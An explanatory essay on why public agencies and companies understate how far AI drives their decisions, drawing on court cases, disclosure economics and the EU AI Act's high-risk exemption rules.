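# Why organizations understate how far AI drives their decisions

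## What counts as relying on AI for a decision, and as underreporting it

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visit from the police. In many of these uses, the software produces a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a draft, and a person formally issues the decision. This arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define that human as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and report more than forty US government policies that require some kind of human oversight or involvement. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the arrangement as fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

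Reliance here means how far the outcomes of an organization's decisions depend on what an AI system produced. A person's signature on a decision doesn't show how much of the outcome came from that person. Underreporting means describing reliance to some audience as smaller than it is, whether through falsehood, omission, choice of words or failure to find out its extent. Organizations can have good reasons to underreport, such as lighter regulation and a more trusting public. Those reasons don't establish that they do underreport, and evidence of the reasons is much easier to find than evidence of underreporting itself.

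### Three measures of reliance

Well before current AI, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The superior has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the superior learns this, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise, as long as their interests do not diverge too far, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, since a blind choice could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore settles the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the superior always holds the right to decide. Overwork lowers *E* because it leaves her less time to look into each project. *Behavioural feasible set*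 (2026) extends the idea to AI systems, which can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the formal sign-off.

A hypothetical agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year, and an AI system recommends approval or refusal for each. Officials sign every decision and change the recommended outcome in 200 cases. Without the recommendations, the same officials would have decided 1,500 of the claims differently. How far does the agency rely on AI?

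Measured by formal authority, the AI makes 0% of the decisions, because it has no right to decide anything. The agreement rate, the share of outcomes that match the AI's recommendation, is 98%. Human reviewers change the other 2% of recommendations, which is the override rate. The counterfactual effect, the share of outcomes that would have differed without the AI, is 15%.

The counterfactual effect comes closest to what reliance means, but it is the hardest of these figures to obtain. An agency can count signatures and overrides from its own files, but nobody observes the same claim decided both with and without a recommendation. Researchers can estimate the effect by withholding the advice at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did so in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge choosing between cash bail and release without a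 deposit saw a risk-scoring tool's output in only some cases. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time otherwise. The estimated net effect was 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, though someone who had only the agreement rate might credit the tool with three quarters of the decisions. The share of decisions that changed could be somewhat larger, because any decisions the advice moved away from the recommendation offset those it moved toward it.

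That result fits the wider research on courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of mostly American studies, found that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them. So a machine's recommendation does not always decide the outcome. However, most of the tools studied are older statistical formulas that use a short list of facts about the defendant, so the finding may not apply to newer systems.

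Laboratory studies usually have participants decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed. An agency that shows its officials the recommendation from the start has no first answer to compare with the final decision. It could still use a method from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares people who receive the advice with a control group who do not, and divides the change in their decisions by the initial disagreement.

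We can apply the method to the claims agency if we assume that, in the 200 overrides, officials decided as they would have without the AI. Unaided, they would then have disagreed with the AI on 1,700 claims. After seeing its recommendations, they disagreed on 200, so they gave way in 1,500 of 1,700 potential disagreements, or 88%.

The agency could say several things about these figures, most of them true in some sense:

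| Public statement | Where it is true | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "Officials decide every claim." | Formal authority | As evidence that the AI has little effect: 1,500 outcomes turned on it |
| "AI only supports our officials." | Formal authority | As a description of its weight, for which it gives no figure |
| "The AI's recommendation stood in 98% of claims." | Agreement rate | As a claim that the AI settled 98%: 8,300 claims would have gone the same way without it |
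| "85% of outcomes would have been the same without AI." | Counterfactual effect | As reassurance, if most of the other 1,500 were refusals |
| "Officials overrule the AI whenever they would have decided differently." | Nowhere | They did so in 200 of 1,700 such claims |

Even the 15% depends on what "without the AI" means. An agency that has cut staff since it bought the system could not decide 10,000 claims by hand, so the realistic alternative might be a long backlog. The figure also doesn't measure how carefully officials reviewed each claim. In the 8,300 claims where officials and the AI would have agreed, the officials may have studied the file or read only the recommendation.

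### Automation bias and nominal review

An official might approve a recommendation that she would not have reached alone for two different reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because it came from a machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that such deference is morally wrong because it interferes with the operator's duty to exercise human judgment.

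The other reason is how the organization sets up the job. In nominal review, a person signs off without the time, information or authority to change the outcome. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a workable test for substantive approval, which requires that the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate. A claims official with two minutes per case and no access to the applicant's file performs nominal review however alert she is. Automation bias can still affect a colleague who has an hour and the full file.

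A US court case provides an extreme example. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, drew up the lists. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He wanted a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters, and he put the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose grants for termination. The notices went out under the name of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. According to the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), McDonald's only part in issuing the notices was letting DOGE use his name. DOGE had overruled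 his objections to some of the cancellations, and he testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT.

A low override rate does not prove that human review is nominal. NEH chairs had historically accepted more than 90% of their expert advisory council's recommendations because they trusted the peer review behind them. Deferring to AI can also produce more accurate decisions. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right on 75% of trials, overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A low override rate is therefore weaker evidence of nominal review when the AI is more accurate. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* treats a rate persistently below 5% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and suggests checking more directly by giving reviewers cases in which the AI's output is known to be wrong and counting how many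 they catch.

### Forms of underreporting

The plainest form of underreporting is a false statement. A Louisiana sheriff's detective swore in an affidavit that "a credible source" had pointed him to a suspect, Quran Reid. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) reported that facial recognition software had produced the name. Reid spent six days in jail before the case against him collapsed.

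Omission is harder to spot, since every sentence in the document may be true. The Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police had used facial recognition, and found that they routinely failed to tell defendants. In Miami, searches figured in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, and about one arrestee in sixteen learned of it. (The department replied that some of those searches served other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts.)

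An organization can also acknowledge the tool but relabel what it does. Police reports described facial recognition matches as identifications made "through investigative means". In the NEH case, the government's lawyers argued that Fox "only" used ChatGPT to bring out context and inform the rationale for each grant. The judge rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" in a passage reproduced in SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*. The word "support" would be fair if officials at the claims agency reached a view on each file before opening the recommendation, and usually kept to it.

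An organization can understate AI's role in the same way by splitting a system into minor parts. Suppose the claims agency has one tool that extracts facts from the application, another that scores its credibility and a third that drafts the letter. It can describe each as a small convenience, even though together they produce the outcome that an official signs. A part-by-part description can miss a lot because, as the EDPS points out, what a decision-support system shows its user often rests on a series of intermediate steps the system has already taken.

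Finally, an organization can underreport by choosing not to find out how much the AI affects its decisions. The claims agency could withhold the AI's recommendation on a few hundred randomly chosen claims and learn within months how much it changes outcomes. If managers decline to run this test because they expect an awkward answer, then tell a regulator they have "no evidence" that the AI changes outcomes, they are underreporting its influence even though their statement is true.

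Honest error and real uncertainty can both look like underreporting from outside. An honest error is a wrong figure, such as a miscounted override rate, that the organization believed on reasonable grounds and corrects when it discovers the mistake. Real uncertainty is common because people are unreliable judges of how far they deferred to an AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) measures whether participants recognized the AI's influence separately from how far their decisions moved, because decisions can shift without a matching change in perception. An official who sincerely says she ignored the recommendation may therefore be wrong. If her agency does not know how much the AI affected the decision, it can honestly say so, but it would be underreporting if it said the effect was very small.

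The remaining possibility is that the organization has actually cut back its use of AI. Some laws impose duties only when AI's part in a decision passes a stated level, and the claims agency might respond by removing AI recommendations from half its cases. Its motive could be the same as that of an agency that merely rewrites its description, but its lower figure would be correct.

### Different audiences, different accounts

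When an organization discloses how far it relies on AI, a regulator can impose duties on it and a court can set its decision aside. Workers may fear for their jobs and applicants may lose confidence in the process, but investors may pay more for a company that automates. A firm therefore has some reason to describe the same system as a modest aid in a regulatory filing and as a source of large savings on an investor call.

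Organizations sometimes have good reason to describe their AI use differently to different audiences. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue for fitting disclosure to its audience, since applicants might use details of a system to game it and competitors might copy it. They also warn that decision-makers can invoke gaming and trade secrecy to protect themselves. A reasonable test is whether the accounts differ only in detail or also in substance. Two accounts of how open Miami police were about facial recognition differ in substance. In January 2024 an assistant police chief told a congressional panel that his department was the first to be "completely transparent" about the technology, but the local state attorney later said that the police had not informed her office of its use in the vast majority of cases.

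### From incentive to conduct

Investigators can use incentives to decide where to look. To show that an organization underreported its use of AI, they need to compare a record of what the AI did with what the organization told someone about it. To show concealment, they also need evidence that the people responsible knew about the discrepancy or deliberately avoided finding out. For the claims agency, an internal trial showing 1,500 changed outcomes, followed by a press release denying any material effect, would be enough.

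Organizations seldom volunteer such evidence. The Post compared internal police logs and records with public reports and court files. In the NEH litigation, the government first filed 27 documents as the complete basis for the terminations, none of which mentioned AI. After the judge ordered it to supplement the record and allowed discovery, the process by which parties must hand over evidence, it produced about 3,700 more, which included the first mention of ChatGPT. Testimony alone would have left it less clear who made the decision. Fox's colleague Nate Cavanaugh maintained that agency heads made the final decision on cuts, according to *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026), but the judge found on the full record that DOGE staff had decided.

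The NEH documents show that the ChatGPT material was left out of the first filing, and McMahon found that the court had received false assurances that the filing was complete. The documents don't show why the material was missing. McMahon found that the government had made no good-faith search, which is not the same as finding that someone set out to hide the use of AI. The documents also don't show how much ChatGPT changed the outcome. DOGE staff also searched for keywords, and they spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, so many of the others might well have been cut without ChatGPT.

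Intent is easier to establish in Coral Springs, Florida, where the police department attached a message to every facial recognition result that read "Please do not document this investigative lead." The department told The Washington Post that Florida law exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure, and that it would name the source if asked in a criminal proceeding. Leaving the software out of written reports was department policy, whether or not those reasons justify it. The instruction also makes it harder to determine how many arrests depended on the software.

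## When understating pays: a model of the choice

An organization that has a reason to understate its reliance on AI may have a better reason to be accurate. One way to compare the two is to put both in money terms. Understating pays when

*K* > *pF* + *B*

Here *K* is the cost the organization avoids by understating, *p* is the chance that someone detects the understatement, *F* is the sanction that would follow, and *B* is the benefit that honest disclosure would have brought. The avoided cost might come from regulatory compliance, a lawsuit, a strike or lost customers. The sanction includes damage to reputation as well as fines.

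Take a hypothetical employer that screens job applicants with AI. If it described its reliance accurately, it would have to follow testing and notice rules that cost $200,000 a year. The fine for a misleading description is $1 million, and accuracy brings no benefit. Understating then pays whenever the yearly chance of detection is below 200,000 / 1,000,000, or 20%. In general the break-even value of *p* is (*K* − *B*)/*F*, and it moves a good deal with the details:

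| Change to the case | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Honest disclosure wins $50,000 of business | 15% |
| A regulator that catches the employer also recovers the $200,000 | 16.7% |
| The fine is $4 million | 5% |
| The fine is $150,000 | None: understating pays even if detection is certain |

These figures are invented, and actual fines and detection rates, such as those under New York City's law on hiring software, can be very different. But 20% is harder to reach than it looks. To punish the employer, a regulator has to look into its hiring, obtain records of what the AI did, and prove that the description was wrong. If each step has a 50% chance of success, *p* is only 12.5%. For a press release or a notice to applicants, there may be no legal sanction, in which case *F* is little more than embarrassment.

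### How a scope threshold raises the stakes

Suppose first that a law has no scope threshold (a minimum level of AI involvement that triggers its duties), and that the cost of compliance rises in proportion to reliance on AI, reaching $200,000 at 100%. An employer whose true reliance is 55% would save $20,000 by reporting 45%. With a $1 million fine, a detection rate above 2% would make understating unprofitable.

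Now suppose the law imposes the full $200,000 on every employer above 50% and nothing on the rest. The same ten-point understatement saves $200,000, and the break-even detection rate rises from 2% to 20%.

If the test uses words rather than percentages, the employer may need to change only a phrase, such as calling the AI's score "one factor that recruiters consider" instead of "the main factor". It could defend such a small change as an honest difference of judgment, so *p* is likely to be low in just the cases where *K* is high. The temptation is greatest just above the threshold, because an employer at 95% would have to tell a much bigger lie to escape the duties and one at 30% has no reason to lie.

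### The unravelling argument

If an argument from economics held here, organizations would gain nothing by staying silent about AI. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. His best policy is to state the true number, however low.

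This process is usually called unravelling. It would work the same way among five employers that rely on AI for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their hiring outcomes, if applicants preferred low figures. When all five are silent, applicants assume that each is at the average, 50%. The employers at 10% and 30% gain by publishing their figures, which raises the average of the silent ones to 70%. The employer at 50% then gains by publishing too, followed by the one at 70%. Only the employer at 90% is still silent, so applicants can infer its figure as well as if it had published it.

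In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved that a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them will, in equilibrium, conceal nothing that matters to a rational buyer. If the buyer's estimate of quality were lower than the full facts would support, the salesman would reveal them, so no estimate is too low. Since a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, none can be too high either. Milgrom suggested that similar models could describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

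Unravelling would reduce *K* to zero for an organization that understates by omission, because regulators, customers and unions would assume the worst of every silent organization and treat it no better than one that admitted relying heavily on AI.

### Why silence may still work

Milgrom assumed that communication is costless, that the salesman cannot misreport, and that the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. An organization's reliance on AI fits none of these assumptions well.

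The classic model of costly disclosure is Robert Verrecchia's (1983), in which a manager must pay to disclose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a general version. A manager discloses only if the value investors would place on the firm after seeing the facts, minus the cost of disclosure, is at least the value they place on a silent firm. To adapt this to AI, suppose that reliance is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across organizations, and that each wants the public's estimate of its own reliance to be low. If disclosing is as unwelcome as a 10-point rise in that estimate, organizations above 80% stay silent. The public then correctly estimates that silent organizations average 90%. An organization at exactly 80% is indifferent, because admitting to 80% with a 10-point penalty is as unwelcome as letting people assume 90%.

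The cost of disclosure could be the price of a trial that measures reliance, or the loss of a commercial secret. It could also be legal, because a regulator that needs evidence before it can impose duties can't act on what it infers from silence, and an organization may face those duties only if it admits the facts. However, Bertomeu and colleagues show that a cost doesn't always stop unravelling. When very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that even firms with poor news disclose it despite the cost. An organization might find it hard to stay silent about AI if the public believed that some undisclosed uses were disastrous.

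Even when disclosure costs nothing, an organization may stay silent if its audience can't tell whether it has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change the firm's future earnings. In models of this kind, a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news, because nobody can verify that a manager is uninformed.

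Suppose that, of 100 organizations whose reliance again varies evenly, 25 have never measured it. The other 75 know their figure, and the 25 of them above two thirds keep quiet. The public sees 50 silent organizations. The half that don't know their reliance average 50%, and the half that are hiding it average 83%. The best estimate for a silent organization is therefore about 67%, which is lower than the true figure for every organization that is hiding it. If 44 of the 100 had never measured their reliance, the estimate would drop to about 60% and a larger share of the others would hide theirs, which gives managers a reason to avoid finding out their own figure.

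Reliance on AI is also hard to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's statement that he is the best ulcer specialist in the world. The claim that "AI only supports our officials" is more like the doctor's. If every organization can make it at no risk, those with low reliance can't use it to distinguish themselves, so unravelling never starts.

Grossman offers a partial remedy. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can guarantee them against breakdown, which is easy to observe. An employer could similarly promise compensation if its recruiters missed more than a stated share of errors that an outside body had planted in the AI's output. That promise would be expensive for an employer whose review was nominal, provided that recruiters couldn't tell planted errors from real ones.

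Audiences have limited attention too. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer allows for this but still doesn't learn the rest. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes how AI suppliers can do much the same by highlighting favourable benchmarks and under-reporting limitations and safety risks. An applicant who doesn't know that an employer uses AI at all is worse off than Milgrom's buyer, because she has no reason to notice the employer's silence.

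Finally, some audiences have only a few possible responses, so small changes in belief may not change what they do. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies this case. For example, three employers might have reliance of 20%, 40% and 60%, and a regulator might impose duties when its best estimate exceeds 50%. If all three are silent, the regulator estimates 40% for each and imposes no duties. The employers at 20% and 40% gain nothing by disclosing, so the one at 60% can avoid duties by staying silent. A scope threshold can therefore weaken unravelling as well as raise the reward for understating.

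### Organizations as agents of the public

The condition *K* > *pF* + *B* includes only the organization's own gains and losses. Cofone and Strandburg explain why these differ from the public's. They treat the public as a principal and the decision-maker as its agent, which is supposed to serve the public's interests but knows more than the public can observe. Public agencies are agents because they exercise delegated authority. Private firms become agents for some purposes when they decide on jobs, housing, education or credit, because laws such as those against discrimination give them duties to the public.

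Such an agent bears most of the costs of disclosure, including liability, damage to its reputation and loss of discretion. Many of the benefits go to other people, such as applicants who can correct a mistake. Suppose accurate disclosure by the hypothetical employer would save wrongly rejected applicants $300,000 a year. That is more than the $200,000 cost of disclosure, but the employer would still gain by understating at any detection rate below 20%.

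Cofone and Strandburg also argue that automation moves discretion rather than removing it. Amazon once developed a CV-screening tool that learned from the company's past hiring and disadvantaged women. The important choices were made in designing the tool, before anyone applied. When an employer describes its recruiters as the real decision-makers, it draws attention to the people who sign off on decisions and away from those who built or bought the system.

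No organization is likely to defend secrecy by saying that it wants to avoid scrutiny. It is more likely to mention gaming, in which applicants use what they learn about a system to look more deserving than they are. For Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four things are true:

- the system's criteria are imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker really wants to know
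- the disclosure concerns characteristics that applicants can change
- changing them is cheap enough to be worthwhile
- the change does not make applicants any more deserving

A charity looking for devoted volunteers could safely reveal that it favours people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, since few would do that just to get the job. If it favoured anyone who had once volunteered for ten hours, applicants could easily game the rule, but it would be a poor rule even if kept secret.

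The concern about gaming is sometimes sound. Police may have an accurate test if they identify gang members by their visits to a hideout, but the gang could defeat it by moving if it learned of the test. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret, gameable test is sometimes the best available when a better one would cost too much.

They judge trade secrecy by whether it encourages useful innovation. The case for it is strongest when a commercial developer has invested heavily in an accurate system that rivals could copy. It is weak when an agency built the system with public money, or when a contract for a custom system has already paid the developer. They think even a sound claim seldom justifies unlimited secrecy.

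Organizations usually don't need to hide how much they rely on a system to stop others from copying or gaming it. A competitor can't copy a system just by knowing that officials override 2% of its recommendations, and an applicant can't change that rate. However, an applicant who learns that no human really reads the file might write it for the software, for instance by stuffing it with keywords.

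Cofone and Strandburg propose "differentiated disclosure". A decision-maker would first publish how outcomes differ between social groups, and its rates of mistaken approvals and refusals, overall and for each group. They see no legitimate objection to publishing either on grounds of gaming or secrecy. Large unexplained disparities would create a presumption in favour of disclosing more, which the decision-maker could rebut. Sensitive details could go to an auditor, an expert agency or a court rather than to the public. These intermediaries can have interests of their own, so it matters who pays them.

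The proposal deals with part of Dye's problem. A decision-maker that could not produce an error profile would fail the minimum standard, and policymakers might ban its system, so it could no longer safely plead ignorance. But an error profile measures how accurate a system is, not how far the decision-maker relies on it. Cofone and Strandburg see little need, on accountability grounds, to disclose the details of a system that is highly accurate for every group, even though such a system might determine the outcome of nearly every case. The public would also need override rates, or the results of trials that withhold the AI's advice, to learn how far the AI drives decisions.

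### What changes the calculation

Audits raise *p*, though perhaps not by enough. A regulator that inspects one employer in ten each year and spots understatement in half of its inspections has a detection rate of 5%. It would have to inspect four in ten to reach the 20% at which understating is no longer worthwhile for the hypothetical employer. A duty to log each AI recommendation beside the final decision would make every inspection more effective, because inspectors could count overrides instead of arguing about what "support" means.

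Whistleblowers can raise *p* even without inspections. Recruiters know how long they spend on each file, even if they know nothing about the software. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting the truth in a given year, 23 of them are enough to raise the chance of detection above 20%.

Regulators can also offer lower penalties to organizations that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) identifies two advantages. The regulator saves the cost of detecting organizations that come forward, and those organizations face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. For example, if an organization faces a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the regulator could fine it $100,000 if it reports itself. The expected penalty would be the same, and the regulator would not have to find the organization.

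Understated reliance complicates this, because an employer that confesses must also start paying the $200,000 a year it has been avoiding. At a 10% detection rate, the expected penalty for another year of understating is only $100,000, so even a full amnesty would not persuade the employer to confess. At 30%, the expected penalty is $300,000 and the employer would rather be honest from now on, but it might worry that suddenly changing its description would expose earlier years. Leniency is most useful here, because it lets an employer that already wants to stop do so safely.

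The timing of a confession also matters. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, by Feess and Walzl, models offenders who learn more about their chance of being caught before deciding whether to confess. An employer might wait until an auditor asks for its logs or a recruiter resigns in anger. A large reduction in the penalty at that point would reward the employer for little more than knowing it was likely to be caught.

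Lawmakers could instead remove the reward for understating by imposing the same duties whether a person or an AI decides. If every employer had to give rejected applicants reasons and check its outcomes for discrimination, none could avoid these duties by describing its AI as a minor aid. Fair credit laws already require lenders to give applicants some explanation for refusing a loan. However, this approach would also burden organizations that use no AI. Duties that make sense only for software, such as testing it, could apply to any use of AI in a decision, however small, because it is easier to prove that an employer used a system than how much weight it had. These measures would not remove the incentive to understate for an employer whose main worry is a strike or a loss of trust.

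### One organization, many decision-makers

The model treats an organization as a single decision-maker, but the people who choose its words may have different stakes. Suppose the chance of detection is 30%, so the employer would do better to be honest. Its head of recruitment earns a $10,000 bonus for keeping the $200,000 off her budget, and would lose $20,000 if the understatement were detected. Her expected loss is $6,000, which is less than her bonus, so understating pays for her. A company lawyer who could lose her licence might insist on disclosure even when understating would be profitable for the company.

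Sometimes nobody does the calculation. A recruiter may copy the phrase "decision support" from a supplier's brochure into a form, and a manager may approve it, without either knowing the override rate. Other people would refuse to mislead a regulator whatever the gain, and the condition has no term for this refusal.

These differences affect which remedies work. Raising the fine on the employer from $1 million to $4 million would not change the head of recruitment's own incentives unless the employer passed some of the loss on to her. A fine on a public agency would affect its managers even less, because taxpayers ultimately pay it. A rule that required a named manager to sign the description and answer for it would change the stakes for the person who writes it.

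## Avoiding high-risk status and automated-decision duties in EU law

Two European Union laws give companies a reason to describe their AI as a minor aid. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems but exempts some that play only a small part in a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions made by a machine alone. Both laws define these limits in words rather than percentages, so a company can try to avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties by making the software's task sound small, and the GDPR's restrictions by making the human reviewer's part sound large.

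### How a system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and elections. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of these uses.

The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, states that purpose, and the organization that uses the system is the deployer. A software supplier therefore usually writes the words that determine a recruitment tool's legal status, even though an employer makes the hiring decisions. An employer can become a provider itself, for instance by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants when the chatbot's supplier had ruled out that use.

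The duties run from Article 8 to Article 27, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and run a quality management system. It must also assess whether the system conforms to the rules, though for most Annex III uses it can do this without an outside body. A deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and workers that it is using the system on them. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision can also demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. The organization would then have to describe its reliance on the AI to someone who might challenge it.

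Estimates of the cost of high-risk status vary widely. When the Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the same proposal put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. High-risk status might therefore add little cost for a medical software company that already has such a system, but a great deal for a start-up. Only one of the technical standards that would settle the details had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

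### The Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an AI system with a listed use as not high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply them. Each condition gives providers a reason to describe their systems in a particular way.

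The first exemption covers a "narrow procedural task", such as detecting duplicate documents or sorting school applications by the grade applied for. A supplier can gain by calling a ranking tool a sorting tool. The Commission would deny the exemption to software that scores documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful", because scoring or labeling them this way involves a value judgment.

Software can also qualify if it improves the result of a completed human activity, such as by polishing the wording of a decision or pointing out contradictions in it. This gives organizations a reason to claim that a human had already decided. Suppose a recruiter spends five seconds on each CV, marks it yes or no, and then lets the software "check" the marks. The organization could describe the software as refining finished work, even though it could reverse most of the recruiter's choices. The Commission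 would rule this out, since an improvement must not produce a materially different result or change anyone's legal or economic position.

The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It allows the AI more influence than the other conditions do, because a person may change a decision after seeing the system's findings. But the original assessment must already be complete, and the reviewer must consider the evidence behind that assessment as well as the system's output. A supplier might be tempted to describe advice on pending cases as quality assurance.

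The last condition, a "preparatory task", is probably the most useful to a supplier that wants to understate its product's role, because most of what happens before a person signs a decision is preparation in some sense. The Commission accepts indexing, searching and linking files, or showing an official the relevant legal provisions, as preparatory. It does not accept a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, which it regards as decisive. The hypothetical benefits agency could not use this condition, even though officials sign every decision, because its AI recommends approval or refusal for each claim.

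All four conditions rest on a more general test in Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, describes such a system as one that does not affect the substance of a decision, and therefore does not affect its outcome. Neither passage sets a numerical threshold for material influence.

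It is not entirely clear how much the general test adds to the conditions. The European Commission writes that a system meeting one of the conditions needs no separate assessment of its risks, although some "might remain". It also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the wording on material influence. A provider relying on the first statement would only have to show that its tool performs, for example, a preparatory task, while one following the second would want to know how often the tool changes outcomes.

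The provider classifies an AI system by its intended purpose before putting it on sale, so an employer's later records of how often recruiters override it don't affect the classification. If recruiters reject half of a tool's rankings, their employer is still using a high-risk system.

An AI system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The AI Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. Grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count. A customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and contents isn't profiling, because it evaluates goods. But a tool that audits hiring decisions loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to say that their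 software "organises" information about applicants and to avoid suggesting that it evaluates them.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, without prior approval from an authority. It must document the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it meets, and why it does no profiling. Once the provider has done this and registered the system, the remaining high-risk duties don't apply to it or its customers. Those duties include automatic logging, so if the provider applies the exemption by mistake, the records that would have revealed the error may never be created.

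### What the Commission's draft would rule out

The European Commission does not accept a person's final say over a decision as a reason to exempt a system from high-risk status. Human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, and the AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The type of human involvement is relevant only as evidence that the software's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

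The Commission also gives an example close to nominal review. An employer uses AI to check applicants' backgrounds and label them low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results but may never open the files of applicants labelled high risk. The Commission concludes that the system materially influences the outcome, and that it performs profiling in any case.

Splitting a system into parts would not avoid high-risk status either. The Commission would assess separate modules for extracting skills from CVs, matching them to the job and drafting rejections as a single system. A module that would qualify for the exemption on its own loses it if the combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI components take linked actions towards a goal. A procedural function keeps the exemption only if it is genuinely separable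 and doesn't feed into the assessment of a case.

A supplier also cannot avoid high-risk status by describing its system one way to regulators and another way to customers. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose covers "promotional or sales materials" as well as instructions and technical documents. The European Commission considers it insufficient to exclude recruitment in the terms of service if the supplier's examples or product positioning promote that use. A supplier that advertises "your five best candidates in seconds" would struggle to argue that its product only files CVs.

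The draft isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described it as a draft on 12 November. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expected a final version by the end of the year. The Commission can also change the exemption's conditions themselves through secondary legislation.

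### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The classification rules, including the exemption, also start on the new date.

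The Commission's November 2025 proposal to abolish registration of exempted systems was one of the points in dispute. Providers would still have documented their reasoning, but only authorities that asked would have seen it, and the public would not have known which providers had claimed the exemption. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

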